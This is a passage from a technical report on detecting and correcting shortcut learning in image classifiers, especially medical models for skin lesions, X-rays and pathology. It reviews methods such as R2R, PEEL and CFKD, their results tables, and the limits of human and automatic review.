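| Changed predictions | no edit changes enough predicted classes | several shortcuts may hide one another |
| Fixed limit | the loop reaches a set number of rounds | the limit says nothing about the remaining shortcuts |

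PEEL's rule can also require unnecessary corrections, because it continues until it finds no usable shortcut, even if the valid feature already outweighs the remaining shortcuts. Stopping when predictions no longer change could save work, but is reliable only under some conditions.

Alavi gives an example with a valid feature of strength 1 and two shortcuts of strength 0.8. If every image has both shortcuts pointing to the correct class, the margin is 2.6. Reversing one shortcut leaves a margin of 1, so the prediction doesn't change and the loop stops. But if both shortcuts point to the wrong class, the margin is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier is wrong.

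The test would work if one shortcut already misled the model on some of the images, because reversing the other shortcut would then change the prediction. Developers using R2R could create such images by inserting several known artifacts at once. They could also check for changes in class scores, which may reveal a shortcut before it changes any diagnosis.

A stopping rule should also test whether earlier corrections worked. PEEL's basic algorithm only tests edits that it hasn't yet adopted, so it can stop even if the network still relies on a shortcut it was supposed to ignore. PEEL's mistake-based version retested earlier edits, but needed a placebo control to avoid false alarms. For R2R, repeating the poisoned test for every artifact corrected so far would check this more directly than a new search.

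Feedback accuracy, which Bender and colleagues use to track CFKD, could be another signal, since it should stop rising once further rounds no longer help. But a plateau doesn't prove that the shortcuts are gone, because the method may have stopped making progress.

### When more rounds do not help

Alavi observed such a plateau with a method that trains a second network to generate image edits. On the two-shortcut version of Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with no rounds and 67.7% whether the limit was one, two, three or six rounds. On the images with four shortcuts, it remained at 0% whatever the limit. The edits often damaged the animal or made only tiny changes, so more rounds didn't teach the classifier to ignore the real shortcuts.

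Retraining only part of the network can also limit progress. A version of PEEL that retrains only the last layer reached 95.7% worst-group accuracy on the two-shortcut Waterbirds, close to the 98.2% from full retraining. That network was pretrained on ImageNet and already had useful features for recognising birds. On the cats and dogs with four shortcuts, last-layer retraining reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. This second network had been trained only on those images, and Alavi concluded that it had never developed features for the animals themselves.

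The same limit may apply to the VGG-16 with the inserted "Clever Hans" text, so more rounds on its last layers would probably have achieved little.

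## What has the cycle achieved in medical imaging?

The largest improvements in the R2R papers involve artifacts that the researchers inserted themselves. Pahde and colleagues also found real artifacts in four medical datasets, but they corrected models for only some of them:

| Real artifact | Images | Mainly appears with | Example masks | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | skin lesions | moles | yes | three networks |
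| "L" marker | hand X-rays | all ages, but looks larger beside small hands | yes | three networks |
| Ruler and skin marker | skin lesions | malignant lesions | yes | VGG-16 only, in the three-round experiment |
| Light reflection | skin lesions | benign keratosis | no | none |
| Pacemaker | chest X-rays | enlarged hearts | yes | none |
| Insertion tube | endoscopy images | healthy findings | yes | none |

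### Band-aids beside moles

In 2023, Pahde and colleagues corrected three networks for relying on the band-aids in ISIC 2019 images. They then pasted band-aids into test images of every class. For each network, the table compares RRR and one other correction method with the uncorrected control. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Correction | Artifact relevance | F1 with band-aid | F1 on untouched images | Accuracy with band-aid | Accuracy on untouched images |
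|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 45.5 | 59.7 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 14.3 | 64.2 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| VGG-16 | p-ClArC | 41.9 | 61.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 33.1 | 68.2 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 83.3 |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 30.3 | 70.4 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-18 | CDEP | 25.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 45.6 | 72.2 | 81.8 | 80.1 | 85.4 |
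| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 34.5 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | p-ClArC | 41.3 | 73.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 85.5 |

Of the three networks, VGG-16 benefited most. RRR reduced the relevance of band-aids by more than two thirds and raised the F1 score on images with band-aids by 4.5 points. In the other two, no method raised accuracy on these images by more than 0.7 points, or about 18 of the roughly 2,500 images in the test set.

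RRR made VGG-16 2.9 points more accurate on images with band-aids but 2.1 points less accurate on untouched ones. If all errors counted equally, the correction would help only in a clinic where more than 42% of the images show a band-aid. p-ClArC improved accuracy on both kinds of image, by 1.5 and 0.2 points respectively, but it hardly reduced the relevance of band-aids.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the network's errors because missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a mole for one. A band-aid pushes the prediction toward "mole", so pasting one into every image can correct some errors on moles while causing others on melanomas. A dermatologist would want to know how many melanomas the network mistakes for moles when a band-aid is present, before and after the correction, but Pahde and colleagues didn't report this.

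### "L" markers beside children's hands

The second real artifact comes from a collection of 12,611 hand X-rays of children. The networks had to assign each image to one of five age groups, based on how mature the bones look. Radiologists often place a lead letter beside the hand to mark it as left or right. The letter doesn't indicate age, but all hands appear at a similar size in the dataset, so a small hand is enlarged together with its marker. A 2 cm letter is one fifth as long as a 10 cm hand, but only one eighth as long as a 16 cm hand. A network could therefore estimate a child's age from the marker's size in the image.

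The clue here is the marker's size, whereas a band-aid is a clue by being in the image. This may be why SpRAy missed the marker, since images with one may not be unusual within their age group.

The corrections had mixed results, again shown as percentages:

| Network | Correction | Artifact relevance | Accuracy with pasted marker | Accuracy on untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 29.6 | 62.2 | 78.6 |
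| VGG-16 | RRR | 9.6 | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 23.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 16.4 | 68.9 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-18 | a-ClArC | 21.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 35.1 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 24.0 | 74.3 | 78.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 35.3 | 72.9 | 77.7 |

In ResNet-18, a-ClArC reduced the damage from a pasted marker from 9.3 to 1.7 points, the best result for any real artifact in the R2R papers. The gain of 7.8 points amounts to nearly 100 of about 1,260 test images, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain all of it. But the paper doesn't report results for repeated training runs, and the same method slightly lowered accuracy on images with markers in EfficientNet-B0. It also reduced ResNet-18's F1 score on untouched images from 72.5% to 70.3%.

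RRR helped all three networks and lowered accuracy on untouched images by at most 0.3 points. This made it the safer choice here, although VGG-16's accuracy still fell by 12.8 points when a marker was present.

The experiment doesn't directly test whether the networks used the marker's size. Pahde and colleagues cut markers out of random images and pasted them into others, but did not report how the marker's size affected the predicted age. A more direct test would be to paste the same letter into an image at several sizes. If the explanation is right, larger letters should make the network predict a younger age.

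### Pacemakers and insertion tubes

The 2025 paper by Pahde and colleagues did less with its real artifacts. For pacemakers, they used 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert that Weng and colleagues had labeled for the presence of a pacemaker. Pahde's group had a CAV and masks, which were all they needed for a correction, but they reported none.

The work on insertion tubes in HyperKvasir was more limited. It showed a few masks but didn't measure how well a CAV could find the remaining images.

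The paper reports correction results only for artifacts that the researchers had inserted. For real artifacts, it supports only the claim that the method can identify them. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because it mentions both "controlled and real-world spurious correlations" and then claims success in identifying and mitigating "these biases". Pahde and colleagues kept this wording in the journal version.

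The gap may exist partly because pacemakers and tubes are hard to paste convincingly into other images. For pacemakers, though, the existing labels would allow a simpler test. Developers could compare how often the network wrongly predicts an enlarged heart in patients with and without a pacemaker. The two groups may differ in other ways, but if the network relied on the device, a successful correction should narrow the difference between their error rates.

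The network's reliance on insertion tubes may stem partly from how the researchers defined the task. They combined HyperKvasir's 23 classes into "disease" and "no disease". The "no disease" group includes two classes of images taken with the endoscope bent back on itself, where its own tube is usually visible. The network could therefore learn to associate a visible tube with a healthy patient. This would be dangerous because doctors also bend the endoscope back to look for disease in places that are otherwise hard to see. Before correcting the model, developers could reduce the problem by adding images of disease taken from the same position.

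### Why the gains on real artifacts are smaller

A correction can regain only the accuracy lost to an artifact, so the next table compares the accuracy regained with the accuracy lost in the 2023 experiments. "2.9 of 8.6" means that the artifact lowered the control's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and the best correction regained 2.9 of them.

| Artifact | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
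|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid (real) | 2.9 of 8.6 | 0.7 of 6.5 | 0.3 of 5.3 |
| "L" marker (real) | 3.5 of 16.4 | 7.8 of 9.3 | 0.7 of 4.5 |
| Text inserted into skin images | 13.3 of 67.8 | 40.1 of 53.9 | 49.2 of 60.6 |
| Text inserted into hand X-rays | 51.1 of 66.7 | 3.1 of 14.3 | 5.2 of 21.1 |

The inserted text did far more damage in most cases, so there was more to regain. It also appeared in only one class, which made it a very reliable clue to that class.

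This explains only part of the difference. The corrections also regained a smaller share of the loss for band-aids (6% to 34%) than for the text in skin images (20% to 81%). Some of the loss may be impossible to regain where a band-aid covers the lesion, and the automatic masks may have missed parts of the real artifacts.

Inserted artifacts are sometimes harder to correct than real ones. On hand X-rays, the best method for ResNet-18 regained 84% of the loss from the real marker but only 22% from the inserted text. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever method did best on the test images.

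The experiments with inserted artifacts show that a correction can work when a network depends heavily on a shortcut, but not how much it will help with a particular real artifact. RR-ClArC, the most effective method for ResNet50 in the 2025 experiments, might do better on band-aids than the older methods, but neither R2R paper tested this.

### A melanoma audit with SemanticLens

Some of the R2R researchers later audited another melanoma classifier in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They trained a VGG-16 to separate melanomas from other skin lesions and wrote two lists of concepts. One contained valid signs, including those from the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to recognise melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The other contained known artifacts, such as rulers and band-aids.

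To match neurons with these concepts, SemanticLens collects images that strongly activate a neuron and passes them through a model trained to relate skin images to text. This gives each neuron $k$ a vector $\vartheta_k$ that can be compared with the vector for each description. The neuron's match with the list of artifacts is

$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{v \in V_{\text{spur}}} \bigl\{ s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \bigr\},$$

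where $V_{\text{spur}}$ contains the vectors for the artifacts, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $\vartheta_0$ is the vector for an empty description. A positive value means that at least one artifact describes the neuron better than no description at all. Neurons that match neither list need a closer look by a person.

CRP then showed how much the classifier used each neuron. Red skin and blue band-aids contributed strongly to the prediction that a lesion was not melanoma, while rulers contributed slightly more to predictions of melanoma.

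Besides removing the 40 neurons linked to artifacts, the researchers retrained the network without the affected images and with hand-made artifacts pasted at random onto the others. Both corrections improved results on clean images, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But only retraining made the network much less sensitive to added artifacts.

The test was fairly demanding because it used real rulers and plasters instead of the hand-made ones from training. The result also suggests a limit to the less resource-intensive corrections that R2R prioritises, because other neurons probably still carried information about the artifacts.

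### Follicles and tumours under the microscope

CFKD, which retrains a classifier on counterfactual images, provides two further cases. Bender and colleagues applied it to images of rat ovaries from a test of whether chemicals harm the development of egg cells. In this test, scientists count the follicles at each stage in the offspring of treated and untreated rats. The classifier judged a follicle's stage by its size instead of its layers of cells, so it could give the wrong counts if a chemical changed the follicles' size without changing their stage.

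CFKD raised average group accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%. Delzer and Bender later reported a starting point of 72.5% for the same dataset, which would reduce the gain from 18.0 to 11.4 points. After the correction, the counterfactual images changed the cell layers instead of the follicle's size, so the classifier had apparently begun to use the layers, which are the valid feature.

This gain is larger than most of the gains for band-aids and "L" markers, even though nobody inserted or strengthened the shortcut. However, average group accuracy favours this kind of correction, because large primordial and small growing follicles count for half of it but make up only 18% of the images. The improvement on an ordinary mix of follicles could be much smaller.

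The second case is tumour detection on Camelyon17, where CFKD raised the average group accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 55.3% to 78.7%. Bender and colleagues also tried UNI, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks) for pathology. When they trained only a new last layer and left UNI's weights unchanged, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%. When they fine-tuned UNI itself, CFKD raised it from 67.9% to 70.6%. UNI thus depended less on the shortcut at first, but it still needed correcting, and CFKD helped it less than it helped the smaller ResNet-18.

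In both microscope cases, a model acted as the teacher in place of a pathologist. The research is also not fully independent of R2R. For example, Klaus-Robert Müller co-authored the SpRAy and ClArC papers as well as the CFKD paper.

### Work by other groups

Other teams have studied the same problems without using R2R. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) presents a method that lets people correct a skin-lesion model's use of rulers, dark image corners and similar features. Like R2R, it combines human judgement with a correction inside the model.

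A team from the University of Washington and Stanford involved doctors more directly. They audited five dermatology classifiers by generating counterfactual images, and physicians then described the changes in medical terms. The audit covered the first part of R2R, in which people interpret what a model uses, but not the correction. It is also closer to practice than the R2R experiments. Classifiers of this kind are already reaching dermatology offices and apps for checking one's own skin, according to *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science.

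Torus AI (2024) reported in a presentation that the model behind its own bellePro app exploits spurious correlations and uses irrelevant information. The company wanted to control what information the model uses and to align its decisions with the rules dermatologists follow. Torus AI's slides and both R2R papers name iToBoS, an EU project on the early detection of melanoma with a full-body scanner. But the slides don't show that the company used R2R or corrected the app.

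### Other hospitals and clinical use

None of these studies followed a corrected model in clinical use or tested one on patients from a hospital absent from the training data. The Camelyon17 experiment concerned differences between hospitals, but Bender and colleagues did not describe a test at a new hospital. The studies are evidence that corrections can change a model's behaviour on research datasets, but not that they have improved any patient's diagnosis.

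Larger models must still be tested this way. In work before *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), the same researchers plotted the internal features of vision transformers trained on a large collection of cancer images and found that the features clustered by medical centre. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) examines whether traces of the hospital in such features also lead to wrong predictions when those traces correlate with the diagnosis.

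The existing datasets would allow a first test of this kind. Camelyon17 records which hospital each image came from, and ISIC 2019 combines several source collections. Researchers could leave out one hospital or collection, complete the whole cycle on the rest, and compare the corrected model with its control on the excluded images. A clinical study would also have to measure whether doctors who use the corrected model miss fewer diseases or order fewer unnecessary procedures.

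## Where do people remain indispensable?

In the R2R cycle, people judge whether an unusual concept is an artifact or medically valid, check the images that score highest along the CAV, choose which concepts the model should unlearn, and decide when to stop. Pahde and colleagues call every step of the 2025 version semi-automated, but they leave the first three decisions to domain experts. They recommend that developers and domain experts judge suspicious concepts together. For example, a developer can see that certain neurons respond to a bluish tint, but a dermatologist is needed to determine whether the tint is a sign of melanoma.

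Explanatory interactive learning demanded more of experts than R2R does, because they had to review predictions one at a time. In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues built on it with a framework where domain experts respond to a model's explanations to bring it into line with scientific knowledge. In R2R, one decision about a cluster can cover hundreds of images. This probably saves a lot of work, but Pahde and colleagues didn't measure how long reviewers took.

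### A user study with six students

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested what happens when people pick out shortcuts from a list of concepts. They used two concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for a set of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. PIP-Net represents each concept by image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses words or phrases such as "forest" or "hooked seabird beak".

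Six computer science graduate students reviewed PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the shortcut is an indoor or outdoor scene. They were told what a shortcut is and warned that the list of phrases included some likely shortcuts. For PIP-Net, they saw ten patches per concept and could also open three full images. The model had 100 to 200 concepts, so they had to look at 1,000 to 2,000 patches per review, compared with 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. For Post-hoc CBM, they had only about 10 to 30 phrases to check.

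The students marked concepts, not images. A method called CBDebug then turned their choices into a weight for every training image. It scores each image for the marked concepts and trains a classifier to tell the real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that pair $i$ comes from the shuffled set, the image's weight is

$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}.$$

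A waterbird on water is typical of the real data and gets a low weight, while a waterbird on land gets a high one. CBDebug also adds patches or pictures of the marked concepts to images, mostly those with low weights, and retrains the model.

The table shows worst-group accuracy as a percentage. In the last column, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo marked the concepts instead of the students.

| Model and dataset | Agreement between students | Original model | Students, removal only | Students, CBDebug | GPT-3.5-turbo, CBDebug |
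|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 97.9% | 71.9 | 74.4 | 79.4 | not tested |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 82.4% | 52.4 | 55.0 | 57.3 | not tested |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 51.4% | 25.8 | 13.9 | 51.9 | 58.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 44.8% | 84.5 | 73.9 | 89.3 | 87.5 |

The students agreed much more about patches than about phrases. A phrase such as "tree-clinging-like body" may be harder to judge because it doesn't show what the model responds to. CBDebug still improved the text models on average, so the correction seems to work despite some disagreement. But the results for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions, and it's unclear how much of that came from the students' choices and how much from differences between the trained models.

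Deleting the marked concepts without retraining made both text models worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that these models had ignored valid concepts in favour of the shortcut and had little left to use without it.

Anyone can see that bamboo is not part of a bird, so the study provides little evidence about judgements that require medical training. The dermatology audit from the University of Washington and Stanford, in which physicians described counterfactual images, came closer to testing such judgements. Enouen and Galhotra describe their sessions as brief but give no times, so their study doesn't show how many hours a concept review would save a doctor.

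### Can software judge what is valid?

The training data alone isn't enough to determine which feature is the shortcut. Alavi includes a short proof of this. For example, suppose that melanomas in the training images usually have an irregular border and a ruler beside them. The two clues conflict when a lesion has an irregular border and no ruler, or a smooth border and a ruler. If the border is the valid sign, the first lesion is a melanoma and the second is harmless, but if the ruler is the valid sign, the reverse is true.

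Any answer a classifier gives for one of these lesions is right under one assumption and wrong under the other, so its accuracies on the conflicting images under the two assumptions add up to 100%. No analysis of the training data can show which assumption is true, because the data fit both equally well.

That information has to come from outside the data, but not necessarily from a person. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned enough about birds from its training text to mark "beach" as irrelevant, and its choices worked about as well as the students'. Automation also let Enouen and Galhotra add two datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%. On skin lesions, using test sets designed to expose reliance on rulers, hair and other artifacts, the AUROC rose from 0.393, which is worse than guessing, to 0.580, which is still poor.

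Software can also propose the shortcuts. In PEEL's mistake-based version, a vision-language model describes the difficult images and the confidently classified ones. CLIP scores how well each of a few hundred words fits the images, and a language model merges the differences into at most 12 suggestions per class. PEEL keeps the eight with the strongest support from CLIP, a language model discards any that describe the object itself, and PEEL tests the rest.

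Alavi scored the confirmed suggestions against lists of keywords fixed in advance. Under the strict rule, PEEL named the known shortcuts in two of five datasets. Under a more lenient rule that ignored plural endings, so that "watermarks" counted as "watermark", it named them in four. In the bird and car datasets, between half and two thirds of the confirmed suggestions named a true shortcut, depending on the dataset and the rule. The naming stage took less than 0.3 hours per run on one graphics processor, so a developer could easily run it as a first pass before asking an expert.

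The stage that separates context from object is less dependable. On CelebA, the language model classified a suggestion about blonde hair as context, although the classifier was supposed to recognise hair colour. If the later checks had let this through, PEEL would have trained the classifier to ignore the feature it was meant to recognise. In one version of Spawrious, a dataset of dogs in different landscapes, the stage also let through suggestions about whether a dog was running or standing.

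A better language model would probably avoid these mistakes, but the rule is also a problem. GPT-3.5-turbo's instructions likewise defined a spurious concept as one that isn't a physical attribute of the object. The size of a follicle is a physical attribute, so the follicle classifier's shortcut would have counted as valid under both rules. An automatic judge for medical images needs a description of the task and of the valid signs, and someone with medical knowledge has to write or check it.

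### What a wrong approval costs

People or software also have to check individual images. In PEEL, an automatic checker does a job similar to that of the teacher in CFKD. It should reject any edit that alters the object the classifier is meant to recognise.

Alavi measured the effect of mistakes by adding wrongly accepted edits to the version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. Each wrong edit showed a bird of the other class but kept the original label. When training corrected only the background, making 5% of the edits wrong cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The wrong edits train the network not to rely on the bird, while the watermark still agrees with the label. The share of swapped-bird test images that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

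The tolerance for such errors also depends on how common each class is. In Alavi's linear theory, if the valid feature is always right, the model can classify every group correctly only while the error rate stays below

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1 + o_{\text{shortcut}}\, o_{\text{class}}}.$$

Here $o_{\text{shortcut}}$ is the odds that the remaining shortcut matches the label, and $o_{\text{class}}$ is the ratio of the common class to the rare one. The watermark matched in 90% of the training images, so its odds are 9. Waterbirds made up 21% of the images, which gives a class ratio of about 3.8 and a limit of about 3%. Alavi first predicted 10%, assuming equally common classes, and added the class ratio after the experiment contradicted that prediction. The formula doesn't apply to wrong artifact labels in R2R, because they distort the CAV and leave the class labels intact.

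Automatic checkers can approve many edits that they should reject. Alavi trained a second network to produce edits that CLIP would accept. CLIP approved 79% of the edits that altered the object in the cat and dog images and 92% of those in the bird images. Some of the edits covered 70% to 99% of a cat or dog picture with stripes and coloured texture. CLIP had only two options, "cat" and "dog", and a probability just above one half was enough for approval.

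Alavi then added a "none of these" option and required a probability of 0.8. CLIP still accepted 56% and 87% of the harmful edits, although the second network now produced few such edits. These rates are close to a worst case because that network was trained to pass CLIP's check.

Ordinary edits also caused problems. Alavi used a text-guided editor that often redrew the whole picture, and a newer vision-language model to check the edits. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 81% of the edits the model accepted had altered the object. Preventing the editor from touching the object worked much better. In the main tests, only one of 6,922 accepted edits of birds and cars then altered the object.

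This leaves the checker little to find, but it requires an accurate outline of the object. In a skin image, the software would need to locate the lesion's edge, and it couldn't remove a ruler lying across the lesion without redrawing part of the lesion.

### Why a small audit can be enough

A person can't review every edit in a large training set, but a random sample can show whether one type of edit is safe. PEEL audits 50 accepted edits of each type. If a sample of $m$ edits contains no errors, the error rate for that type is, with 95% confidence, below

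$$\bar\delta = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

For 50 edits, this is 5.8%. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a sample of 50 is as informative about 500,000 edits as about 5,000.

PEEL discards an edit type if the upper limit on its error rate exceeds 15%, which happens when four or more of the 50 sampled edits are wrong. In the bird experiment, all 50 edits that swapped the bird were wrong, so the audit removed this type. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 85.6% in that experiment, and from 71.3% to 60.8% on the cats and dogs with four shortcuts.

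An audit of this size catches an edit type that is usually wrong, but it can miss a smaller error rate that still does harm. A type with 5% wrong edits, the rate that caused the 30-point loss, would pass PEEL's audit about three times in four. Auditors should therefore choose the sample size according to how many errors the training can tolerate. The table combines the two formulas, assuming that the audit finds no errors:

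| Remaining shortcut | Share of the rarer class | Error limit | Edits to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | 21% | 13 |
| matches the label in 90% of images | 50% | 10% | 29 |
| matches the label in 90% of images | 21% | 2.9% | 103 |
| matches the label in 90% of images | 5% | 0.6% | 514 |

The error limits come from a linear model, and accuracy in the cat and dog networks fell gradually rather than at a sharp threshold, so the table is only a rough guide. It suggests that a rare disease requires a few hundred checks, far fewer than the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019.

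No person took part in these audits. Alavi used the known contents of the images where possible and a second model elsewhere, so the case for a small human audit is inferred from the arithmetic. It also assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes. The first automatic criterion flagged 2% to 14% of the unedited images as wrong, and Alavi had to replace it.

Even with the new criterion, the audit on CelebA rejected the edits for "man", because 11 of 33 seemed to have changed the hair colour or the person. In two other runs, the audit rejected every confirmed suggestion, so PEEL returned the uncorrected model. A person could have checked in a few minutes whether those rejections were justified.

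R2R developers could audit their artifact labels in the same way, by checking a random sample of the images labelled clean. This would complement the relabelling loop, whose reviewers see only the top-ranked images. A random sample measures how many labels are wrong but is a poor way to find rare artifacts. If 1% of the images labelled clean contain a ruler, a sample of 50 has a 60% chance of including no rulers.

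### Choosing what to unlearn and when to stop

An expert may have good reason to keep a concept that looks like a shortcut. Enouen and Galhotra mention concepts that the expert knows will remain reliable in practice. A pacemaker could be one in a model that estimates overall heart risk. Their students could only keep or remove a concept for the whole task, so they could not indicate that aneurysms, for instance, are valid for one grade of retinopathy and misleading for another.

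Sometimes developers can apply every candidate change instead of choosing among them. In an experiment with text, Alavi trained a model on all 12 kinds of harmless rewriting. It scored 64.7% on a test designed to expose shortcuts, compared with 62.8% when the mistake-based version of PEEL selected the rewrites and 59.0% without any rewrites. Developers of medical models could likewise vary the brightness of every X-ray without first proving that the model relies on it. Someone would still have to confirm that the change leaves the signs of disease intact.

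Pahde and colleagues suggest giving the search a list of expected concepts so that it can concentrate on unexpected ones. Experts could write most of this list before the first round, which would leave them fewer concepts to judge later.

Software can apply a stopping rule, such as PEEL's test for edits that still change the scores, but people have to set its thresholds. They also have to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up to make a model less dependent on a shortcut. For a melanoma classifier, that means weighing missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies, and the answer may differ between a specialist clinic and an app people use at home.
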